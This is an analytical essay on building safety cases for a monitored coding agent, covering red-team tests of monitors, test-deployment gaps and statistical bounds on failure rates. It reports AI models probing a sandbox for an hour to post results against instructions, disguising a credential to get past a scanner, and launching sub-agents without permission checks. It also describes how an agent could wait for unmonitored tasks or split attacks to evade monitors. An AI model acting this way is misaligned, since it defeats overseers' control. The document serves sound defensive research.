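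The test never matches deployment exactly. Some differences are harmless because they make the test harder for the safeguards than real use, but differences that make attacks easier in deployment are dangerous. Suppose all three successful attacks under the lenient setting came from 60 attempts that involved the customer database. The failure rate was then 5% on database work and zero on everything else, and it averaged 1% only because database work made up a fifth of the test. If database work makes up three fifths of the agent's real work, the average rises to 3%, and an agent that attacks only during database work succeeds 5% of the time. The company can make this correction only for the kinds of work it tested, because it has no failure rate for the rest.

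### Tasks, permissions and tools

The best way to make test tasks realistic is to take them from real use. OpenAI does this by taking recent conversations with an older model, replacing that model's replies with the new model's, and counting how often the new replies are bad. After release, it measures the real rate and checks the forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports results for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of 11 cases, the forecast was closer to the real rate than the older model's rate was, and in 4 of 4 it was closer than a forecast from deliberately difficult prompts. Those numbers are small, but comparing a forecast with what happened later is the most direct check on realism. Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data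 predict real-world AI misalignments?*, investigate whether public ones could take their place.

The company could draw its scenarios from a random sample of last month's coding tasks. Replaying these is harder than replaying a conversation, because the agent changes files and servers as it works, and someone has to rebuild them before the task can be run again. Old tasks may also be easier than the ones a new agent will get, since staff tend to give a better agent harder work.

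An agent's actual permissions can differ from the documented ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests in another organisation's environment. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model look for holes in it first, under close human supervision. The company making the safety case should check its deployment the same way, by testing what the agent can access instead of copying the list from its access policy.

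A new tool can also bring out behaviour that no test has covered. Anthropic trained a model to wait until it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file before putting bugs into code. Anthropic's audit missed this behaviour, but its monitoring detected it. A company that gave its agent a shared memory after the test would have to repeat the test with the memory in place.

### Long tasks

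A monitor may do worse on long tasks because the harmful part is a smaller share of what it reads. In Anthropic's April tests, the monitor for internal use flagged 87% of the attacks in one difficult set, but 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of harmless work before each attack. On a set of Anthropic's own examples, it flagged 87% whether 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of harmless work came first. The difficult set had only 20 attacks, so these figures don't give a general rule. The company therefore has to test its monitor at the lengths its agent will reach.

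Long tasks also give a model more time to try things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring, it did unwanted things that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In a test that stopped after 30 minutes, the sandbox would have appeared to work.

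In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner recognised a login credential in the first attempt and blocked it. The model disguised the credential and tried again. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a control that judges one action at a time may miss the sequence.

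OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to do better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole course of a task and can pause it and alert the user. To test the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

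The replay resembles deployment more closely than the earlier evaluations did because it starts from real situations, but it is still weak evidence for a safety case. OpenAI gives no counts, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. It could not rebuild the environments perfectly, and the model did not always attempt the same action again. The replay also covers only failures that someone had noticed. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on one machine, and it had no effect only because it timed out. Developers writing a safety case should score such an action by what it would have done, and OpenAI does not explain its severity scale.

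OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should pair testing with limited, monitored use. This works well for harm that people can undo, but less well for leaks. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the idea in their own entries. If the coding agent's first failure in a pilot is a leak of customer data, the company will learn about the problem too late to prevent that leak.

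### Many agents at once

The company's red team ran one agent at a time, but staff may run hundreds. Several agents can pass information to one another, split an attack into harmless-looking parts, or raise so many alarms that reviewers fall behind.

Agents can also start other agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name, describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. Monitoring covered neither the agent nor its sub-agents. Anthropic found out only because one sub-agent deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm that.

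To narrow this gap, the red team should control as many copies as staff will run, with the same ways to communicate and the same ability to start more. If that is too expensive, the company can limit the deployment to what it tested, for instance by blocking sub-agents.

### Reviewers who know about the test

Suppose the monitor flags 1% of harmless tasks, or about 100 a day. If the red team adds 20 attacks on the day of the test and the monitor flags them all, a sixth of the flags are attacks and the reviewers stay alert. In deployment they might read 9,000 harmless flags over 90 days without seeing one attack.

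Anthropic has had a similar problem in training. Its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

An unannounced test works best if the company adds a few red-team attempts to the ordinary queue over several weeks. The company should record how many of them the reviewers escalate and how long that takes. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that developers publish both figures. Anthropic ran a similar test of the automated filter between its monitor and its reviewers. It inserted five red-team transcripts into a day of real traffic, and the filter forwarded four. Five is a very small sample, and the exercise did not test the reviewers.

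### Coverage

A red-team result applies only to the activity that the tested safeguards cover. If the coding agent's monitor covers 98% of tasks and an attack is equally likely on every task, 2% of attacks go unmonitored. Unless something else stops those attacks, even a perfect monitor leaves a failure rate of 2% per attempt. If the agent can tell which tasks are unmonitored, it can wait for one, and the failure rate could approach 100%. The company therefore needs to know what share of tasks is unmonitored and whether the agent could identify them.

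Anthropic argued in April that the gaps in its own monitoring were more like random ones. The monitoring covered most internal agent use, but a sufficiently aware model could have predicted some of the gaps, and there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses, its answers did not include these. Anthropic therefore treated the missing coverage as a fixed loss of detection. The omission is reasonable but modest evidence, since a model could identify a weakness without reporting it. Anthropic left the details out of the public version to keep them out of future training data, and it acknowledges relying partly on obscurity.

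Sampling makes coverage harder to state as one number. In April, one of Anthropic's monitors read every output with written reasoning from the most common agent tools, for most internal users. A second monitor, which also received the prompts, read 25% of the actions taken through those tools and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If the sampling is independent, the chance that the second monitor checks at least one action in a ten-action task is 94% at the 25% rate (1 − 0.75^10) and 2% at the 0.2% rate. If the harm takes only one action, the chance that the second monitor checks it is just the sampling rate, 25% or 0.2%.

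Coverage can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a misuse safeguard that did not run on one stream of traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of their flags. Anyone who checked only the log would have seen no flags and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. The company should therefore count the agent's tasks from an independent source, such as server records, and compare that count with the number the monitor read.

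Developers can also overlook whole categories of activity. Anthropic found in August that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, in its containment and monitoring work. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

### Anthropic's April correction

A test can also cover only part of a safeguard. Anthropic published its report on Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it three days later. One correction concerned the previously described test of the system that monitors training for reward hacking.

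Anthropic originally wrote that it ran the monitoring on "a diverse set" of realistic reward hacks and on data previously shown to make models misbehave more broadly. In the corrected version, Anthropic drops the word "diverse" and says it ran "a key component" of the monitoring on a set of reward hacks and on several datasets from earlier papers. According to the list of changes, the red-teaming covered one key component and not the full system. The correction does not name the component.

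The results stayed the same. The monitoring caught about 90% of the reward hacks often enough to rate them as severe, and it reliably caught all the datasets. Anthropic also kept its conclusion that the monitoring gives "strong (though not perfect)" visibility into such behaviour. But that conclusion is about the whole system, so it now needs an extra claim about how the component relates to the rest of the system.

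If the other components only add flags, the whole system catches at least as many attacks as the part Anthropic tested, but it may catch fewer if a later step discards some flags. In a hypothetical system where the first step catches 90% of attacks and a filter keeps 80% of those, reviewers see 72% of attacks.

The result also provides little evidence about Anthropic's internal deployment, where a different system monitors the agents. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks red-teaming that system, but Anthropic says it did not run end-to-end red-teaming on adversarially generated transcripts. A reader of the first version could easily have mistaken a test of one component, used during training, for evidence that monitoring as a whole was sound. A safety case should therefore state which version and parts of the safeguard each number applies to.

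### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that this could undermine the evaluations that developers' frameworks rely on.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts from developers' published evaluations and from real deployments to measure how reliably frontier models recognise the evaluations. It also measures how recognisable each evaluation is, so testers can find the ones that most need work. Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that all the models it studied distinguish evaluation from deployment internally, in at least some layers.

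A model that recognises a test does not always change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on what the models do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition score therefore doesn't prove a result wrong, but it makes the result harder to trust. One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

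When Anthropic tried suppressing Mythos Preview's internal signs of recognising a test, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic did not use this technique in its most realistic tests, and it relied more on monitored internal use. Real use avoids the problem of test recognition because it is not a test, although it contains few extreme situations. OpenAI's simulated deployments come close to real use in this respect. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected the simulations of being tests about as often as they suspected real conversations, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

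Evaluation awareness weakens evidence about a model's inclinations more than it weakens other kinds of evidence. Suppose a model acts badly in 1 in 1,000 tempting situations. If it never recognises a honeypot, it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 of them (0.999^1,000). If it recognises 80% of them and behaves well in those, the tester still reports 1,000 honeypots, but only 200 test the model's inclinations, and its chance of passing rises to 82%.

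Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for a control evaluation, because the red team knows it is in a test and has instructions to attack anyway, but it can still affect the result. An untrusted model that plays the red team may recognise the test and hold back. If the monitor is also a model and recognises invented attacks, it may be stricter than it would be in real use, or more honest about a copy of itself. Anthropic ran a few small tests of whether its models would overlook bad behaviour by another copy and saw nothing concerning, but it thought the scenarios were probably not very realistic. The company can check its own monitor by mixing red-team attempts into real traffic.

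A model can also mistake deployment for a test, and may then do things it would otherwise avoid. In the July incidents, testers had told the models that their environments were simulated. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away evidence that they had reached the real internet.

### A checklist for the coding agent

The company can close a gap between the test and the deployment by extending the test or by restricting the deployment until it matches the test. Reviewers need facts about real use that developers seldom publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied private information about how they use and monitor AI internally, though they could redact it or withdraw without explanation. GovAI wants developers to publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.

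For the coding agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Feature | In the test | In the deployment | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 invented scenarios, a fifth of the attempts on database work | 10,000 tasks a day, three fifths on database work | Adds scenarios from a random sample of real tasks and reweights the failure rate |
| Permissions and tools | The listed permissions, checked before each run | The same list, plus a shared memory that one team wants | Scans what the agent can reach; blocks the memory until the red team has tested it |
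| Length of work | Up to 2 hours | Some tasks run for 3 days | Stops tasks at 2 hours until it has tested longer ones |
| Number of agents | One | Up to 200 at once, able to start sub-agents | Blocks sub-agents and repeats the test with 200 copies |
| Human reviewers | Knew about the test; a sixth of flags were attacks | About 100 flags a day, almost all harmless | Adds unannounced attacks to the queue and records the response times |
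| Coverage | The monitor read every task | The monitor reads 98% of tasks | Blocks unmonitored tasks and checks the count against server records |
| Parts of the safeguard tested | The monitor and the reviewers, separately | The monitor, a filter and the reviewers, in sequence | Runs attacks through the whole sequence |
| Evaluation awareness | The red team had instructions to attack; the monitor could probably recognise invented data | The monitor sees real data | Repeats some attacks within real traffic; accepts the remaining doubt and adds a safety margin |

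## Turning test results into a bound on the failure rate

The company with the coding agent needs an upper bound on its safeguards' failure rate, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the test results. Even if the test matched the deployment perfectly, stopping all 300 attempts would not show that the failure rate is zero, because safeguards that let through 1 attempt in 500 would stop 300 in a row more than half the time.

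### When no attempt succeeds

Call the failure rate p, so that the safeguards stop any one attempt with probability 1 − p. If p is the same for every attempt, and no attempt's outcome depends on another's, they stop all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. For 300 attempts this gives:

| True failure rate | Chance that all 300 attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

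By convention, testers usually rule out any rate that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, p is 0.99%, or about 1.0%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% upper bound.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 attempts. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to 1.5%.

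The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

The company will accept only a 0.1% chance of a leak over 90 days. Even if the agent gets only one attempt before the company shuts it down, a bound of 1.0% is ten times too high, unless the company can also show that the agent will probably never try. To lower the bound to 0.1% by testing alone, the company would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

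### When a few attempts succeed

Under the lenient setting, 3 of the 300 attempts succeeded. The probability of exactly k successes in n attempts comes from the binomial formula, which Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), also use to model software failures:

P(k successes) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed. The bound is the value of p at which the chance of three or fewer successes is 5%. This value is about 2.6%. At that rate, the chances of zero, one, two and three successes are about 0.04%, 0.3%, 1.3% and 3.4%, which add up to roughly 5%. No simple formula gives p directly, but a spreadsheet's inverse beta function can compute it from a probability of 0.95 and the parameters k + 1 and n − k (here 4 and 297).

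| Successes in 300 attempts | Measured failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

A safety case that reported only the measured 1% for the lenient setting would understate what the data allow by a factor of 2.6.

### Attempts that succeed or fail together

These bounds assume independent attempts, and the company's attempts probably were not independent. The red team made 15 attempts in each of 20 scenarios. Suppose the scenario alone determines the outcome, because the monitor either can interpret that kind of work or can't. The 15 attempts in a scenario are then one test repeated 15 times, so the company has 20 results instead of 300, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

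The truth is likely to lie somewhere between 1% and 14%. Statisticians describe it with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if attempts in the same scenario are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With m attempts per scenario, n attempts are worth roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. This is only a rough guide when there are no successes, but it shows how quickly the evidence shrinks:

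| Correlation within a scenario | Independent attempts that 300 are worth | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

The company cannot estimate ρ from 300 identical outcomes. The lenient setting produced only three successes, which hints that attempts in the same scenario don't always succeed or fail together. If they did, successes would have come in batches of 15. The monitor's suspicion scores also help. If they vary little within each scenario but widely between scenarios, attempts in the same scenario are strongly correlated.

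The same problem occurs in ordinary software, where similar inputs tend to arrive in runs and all trigger the same fault. Salako and Zhao model these runs with a second number, λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals the failure rate p, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, a system passes n tests with probability 1 − p however large n is, so a thousand tests provide no more evidence than one. For a system with a 1% failure rate, their formula gives a 22% chance of passing 300 tests when λ is 0.5 and a 73% chance when λ is 0.9, compared with 5% if the tests were independent. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make a reliability assessment extremely optimistic.

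One attempt in each of 300 unrelated scenarios would restore the 1.0% bound. Unrelated scenarios are hard to produce, though, since a small team that invents all 300 may give them the same blind spot.

### Why red-team attempts are not a random sample

A polling company can generalise from 1,000 voters because it picks them at random. Similarly, software testers can estimate a program's failure rate if their test inputs are statistically representative of the inputs in real use. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that a faulty program fails every time it receives an input that triggers the fault, and that the uncertainty is about when such an input will next arrive. If the test inputs are not representative, the results do not directly support any claim about reliability. Engineers tested the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear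 plant intensively, but because the tests did not represent real demands, the assessors had to rely on expert judgement of all the evidence together.

The bound holds only for attempts like those tested, in the proportions tested. A red team doesn't choose its attacks at random, and a hostile agent wouldn't either. Suppose the 300 attempts were divided equally among three kinds of attack. The bound for the mixture is 1.0%, but for each kind alone, no attack succeeded in 100 attempts, which gives a bound of 3.0%. An agent that always used the same kind could therefore have a 3% chance of success without contradicting the data. The test sets no bound for a fourth kind that nobody tried.

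The red team also learns during the test, so p may rise. Butler and Finelli assume a constant rate and point out that a changing rate requires even more testing. If the team worked out its best methods only by attempt 200, the relevant result is the 0 of 100 from the remaining attempts, and the bound is again 3.0%.

The company can get closer to a random sample by having a model generate the attacks from fixed instructions, with a new scenario each time. The bound is then valid for that attacker. Applying it to the deployed agent still requires the elicitation assumption, which running more attempts does not support.

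### Tuning the safeguards on the test

Suppose the blue team adjusts the monitor to catch the three attacks that succeeded under the lenient setting, and none succeeds when the company reruns the same 300 attempts. The company could not report a bound of 1.0%, because the adjustment may work only on those three attacks.

Littlewood discusses the equivalent problem with repaired software. A repair may fail or introduce a new fault, and the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. His cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests since the last repair. For a safeguard that learns from examples, those tests must also be ones that the blue team has not seen.

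To avoid this, the company could write 40 scenarios, give the blue team 20 to work with, and keep the other 20 for a single final test. It should split the tests by scenario, not by individual attempt. If 10 attempts from a scenario go to the blue team and 5 go into the final test, the blue team can tune the monitor to that scenario using the 10, and the monitor can then pass the 5 without being any better at unfamiliar work. If the blue team changes anything in response to the final test results, those 20 scenarios become practice material, and the next final test needs new ones.

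Selection can invalidate a result even when nobody cheats. Suppose the company tests ten versions of the monitor, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on separate sets of 300 attempts, and deploys one that stops all 300. Each version has a 5% chance of doing so, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The company can allow for this by testing the chosen version again on held-out scenarios, or by requiring a higher confidence level for each version. With ten versions, dividing the 5% error probability by ten raises the bound for 0 failures in 300 attempts from 1.0% to about 1.8%.

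Decisions about individual attempts can have the same effect. If one attempt in 300 succeeds and a judge then excludes it as unfair, the bound falls from 1.6% to 1.0%. The judge should therefore decide whether an attack is fair before anyone knows whether it worked. The company also has to fix the number of attempts beforehand, because otherwise the team could stop while the results look good.

### How low a failure rate testing can establish

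Engineers ran into the limits of this kind of evidence long before AI developers did. Littlewood calculates that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and that 1 in 10,000 requires 46,000. Showing that the rate is ten times lower requires ten times as much testing. Engineers did run such a test on the Sizewell software. But the example safety case described earlier uses a level of 1 in 10 million for a catastrophic event. If the company had to demonstrate that level for each attempt, it would need about 30 million attempts without a failure for 95% confidence.

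Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to see an aircraft system fail in testing. A system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

They allow an exception for systems that rarely have to act and that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month but each test takes a tenth of a second, only 16 days of testing would support the same claim. A control evaluation partly shares this advantage, because attacks in deployment may be rare while a red-team model can make thousands of attempts in parallel. The advantage disappears if each attempt takes hours of agent work or a person has to score it.

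Repeatedly fixing faults does not avoid the limit. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system whose engineers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 seconds to 74,364, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 seconds to 1,054. Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Rounds of red-teaming and patching probably bring similarly diminishing returns, and a hostile model could deliberately search for the rare faults.

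Testing several safeguards separately and multiplying their failure rates gives a lower figure, but it assumes that they fail independently. Under that assumption, if the monitor misses at most 1% of attacks and the human reviewers miss at most 1%, the two together miss at most 0.01%. Butler and Finelli warn against this step. In their example, three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails if two versions are wrong together. At one run a second, the probability of system failure in each hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they don't.

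Experimental evidence supports the warning. Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. An attack disguised well enough to get past the monitor may likewise be harder for a person to recognise. If the two safeguards always missed the same attacks, the combined miss rate would be 1%, a hundred times the figure obtained by multiplying their separate rates. The bound should therefore come from tests that run each attack through both safeguards in sequence.

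Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that engineers can now simulate far more tests, which makes doubts about the test equipment and the scoring relatively more important. If 30,000 attempts produce no recorded success, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.01%. If the scoring program misses half of all leaks, the bound rises to 0.02%. If the program cannot detect a certain kind of leak, another 30,000 attempts will not reveal one. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common reading that their 1993 paper set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

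### Adding evidence from before the test

A developer usually knows something about its safeguards before it tests them. Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the test results. The assessor begins with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it after the test. This produces the statement most people want, such as a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, but its reliability depends on the prior.

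Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no useful prior knowledge. After software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, this observer should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. By the same reasoning, after 300 failed attempts, the company should assign a 50% chance that the next 300 would all fail, and about a 9% chance that the next 3,000 would. An observer who believes, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that the typical time to failure is a million hours must have almost believed it before the testing began.

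Conservative Bayesian inference avoids part of the problem. The assessor states only the parts of the prior that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic result. Suppose the company built two earlier monitors in the same way, and extensive tests found that both had failure rates below 0.1%. For someone who starts with no view on how often a method works, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works again after n successes in n trials at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Here, that gives a 75% chance that the new monitor's failure rate is also below 0.1%. They think even this is probably optimistic, because a new product is rarely as similar to the old ones as the formula requires.

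The company can now work out its confidence after the 300 failed attempts. For the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, the worst case puts the 75% at a rate of exactly 0.1% and the remaining 25% just above 1%. Safeguards at 0.1% stop 300 attempts with a probability of 74%, and those just above 1% do so with a probability of 5%. The worst-case confidence is

(0.75 × 0.74) / (0.75 × 0.74 + 0.25 × 0.05) ≈ 98%

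For the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, the worst case puts the remaining 25% of the probability just above 0.1%. Safeguards with that rate would do almost exactly as well in the test as safeguards at 0.1%. Confidence in this claim, which is the one the company needs, therefore stays at 75%, even though the test greatly raised confidence in the weaker claim.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, instead derive the worst case for the chance that a system will handle a given number of future demands without failing. With the company's figures, their formula gives at least a 69% chance that another 300 attempts would all fail. The worst-case prior puts the 25% at a failure rate of about 0.36%. A system with that rate could quite easily have got through the first 300 attempts without failing,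 but could well fail in the next 300. Salako and Muhammad emphasise that the most pessimistic prior for one claim may not be pessimistic for another. A company that used the same "conservative" prior for every claim in its safety case could therefore still be too optimistic about some of them.

Salako and Zhao also apply the method to doubts about independence. The assessor states how likely the outcomes are to be correlated, and the calculation takes the worst case consistent with that probability. A company unsure how correlated its 15 attempts per scenario were can then include that doubt in the calculation instead of choosing a correlation it cannot measure.

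### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an attempt that fails once might succeed if repeated. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to get more information out of a small test. They estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test to the highest they would find among a much larger number of queries.

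The extrapolation relies on a regular pattern in how the highest risk grows with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in a typical 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, or 10^−3, and the riskiest in a typical 1,000 has a 1% chance, or 10^−2. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −3 to −2. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a chance of about 10^−1.33, or 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10^−0.89, or 13%. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once might well not have seen the behaviour at all.

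Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on Claude models, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, they did so in 72% of cases. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest. Underestimates matter most for a safety case because they make a deployment look safer than it is.

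The average error was less reassuring, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average. A single forecast of this kind would be weak evidence that a risk is below 0.1%.

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Much of this advantage disappeared in the cases a developer would care about most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one.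 There, the errors were 14 points for their method and 18 for the simpler one. They also caution that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

A red team could borrow the method by running each attack many times and extrapolating from the attacks that came closest to succeeding. This would provide more evidence than 300 attacks that each failed once, though Jones and colleagues did not test the method on safeguards. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, which is roughly the ratio of the coding agent's 900,000 tasks to a test of 900. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test queries came from the same source as those in deployment, and that nobody adapted their queries to the model. An agent that studied the monitor and waited for a good opportunity would violate both assumptions.

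## Weighing safety against usefulness

If the red team's attempts were independent, the company's tests put an upper bound of about 1.0% on the strict setting's failure rate and 2.6% on the lenient setting's. But the strict setting interrupts five times as much harmless work. To choose between them, the company has to measure safety and usefulness separately, then decide how much of one it will give up for the other.

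### The two measurements

Evaluators usually define safety as one minus the failure rate under red-teaming. By that measure, the lenient setting scores 99% and the strict one 100%, although the bounds only support claims of 97.4% and 99.0%, respectively.

Usefulness is the share of the model's unrestricted performance that remains once the safeguards are on. Suppose the coding agent completes 800 of 1,000 ordinary test tasks without safeguards, 796 under the lenient setting and 780 under the strict one. Its usefulness is then 99.5% under the lenient setting and 97.5% under the strict one. The tasks lost to the safeguards are those that a reviewer wrongly refused or did not get to in time.

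The choice of test tasks also affects measured usefulness. If the company cuts off the agent's internet access and then tests it only on offline tasks, measured usefulness will be 100%, no matter how many of the company's staff need the agent to use the internet.

This share also leaves out delays and reviewers' pay. A task that finishes three hours late still counts as complete. The company should therefore record time, computing and staff separately. The lenient setting flags 1% of the 10,000 daily tasks, and reviewing these 100 tasks at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours a day. The strict setting flags 5%, which takes 125 hours. If a person can read flags carefully for five hours a day, the company needs 5 reviewers for the lenient setting and 25 for the strict one.

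### The trade-off curve

The two settings are different thresholds for the monitor's suspicion score, above which it holds a task for review. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and more harmless work. Testers can plot the failure rate against the false alarm rate at each threshold, and the points form a curve. Here is an invented one for the coding agent, with 300 red-team attempts at each threshold:

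| Threshold | Successful attacks | False alarm rate | Review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 24 | 0.2% | 5 hours |
| 70 (lenient) | 3 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 50 (strict) | 0 | 5% | 125 hours |
| 30 | 0 | 20% | 500 hours |

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The company can discard a dominated setting without deciding how much it values safety. Neither the lenient nor the strict setting dominates the other, because each is better on one measure.

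On these figures, the strict setting appears better than the threshold of 30, since both stopped every attack and the strict setting needs a quarter as much review. However, the test may have been too small to detect a difference in safety between them.

A better monitor moves the whole curve, and using the current monitor more selectively can too. Suppose all three successful attacks under the lenient setting involved the customer database, which accounts for 6,000 of the 10,000 daily tasks. The company could use the strict threshold for database work and the lenient one for everything else. If false alarms are equally common in both kinds of work, the monitor would flag 340 tasks a day, which would take 85 hours to review. On the existing results, this mixed setting dominates the strict one, with no successful attacks and 40 fewer hours of review. The company would have to confirm that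 with new attacks, because it chose the split after seeing where the old ones succeeded and because a hostile agent could shift its attempts to work under the lenient threshold.

A safety case should report both measures, with the number of attempts they are based on, rather than combine them into one score such as their average. The average is 99.25% for the lenient setting and 98.75% for the strict one, which ranks the lenient setting higher even though its measured failure rate is 1% and the company accepts only a 0.1% chance of a leak over the whole deployment. Safety scores of 99% and 99.9% differ by only 0.9 points, but the first means ten times as many successful attacks. In an average, two points of usefulness can outweigh that difference.

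### Is the strict setting really safer?

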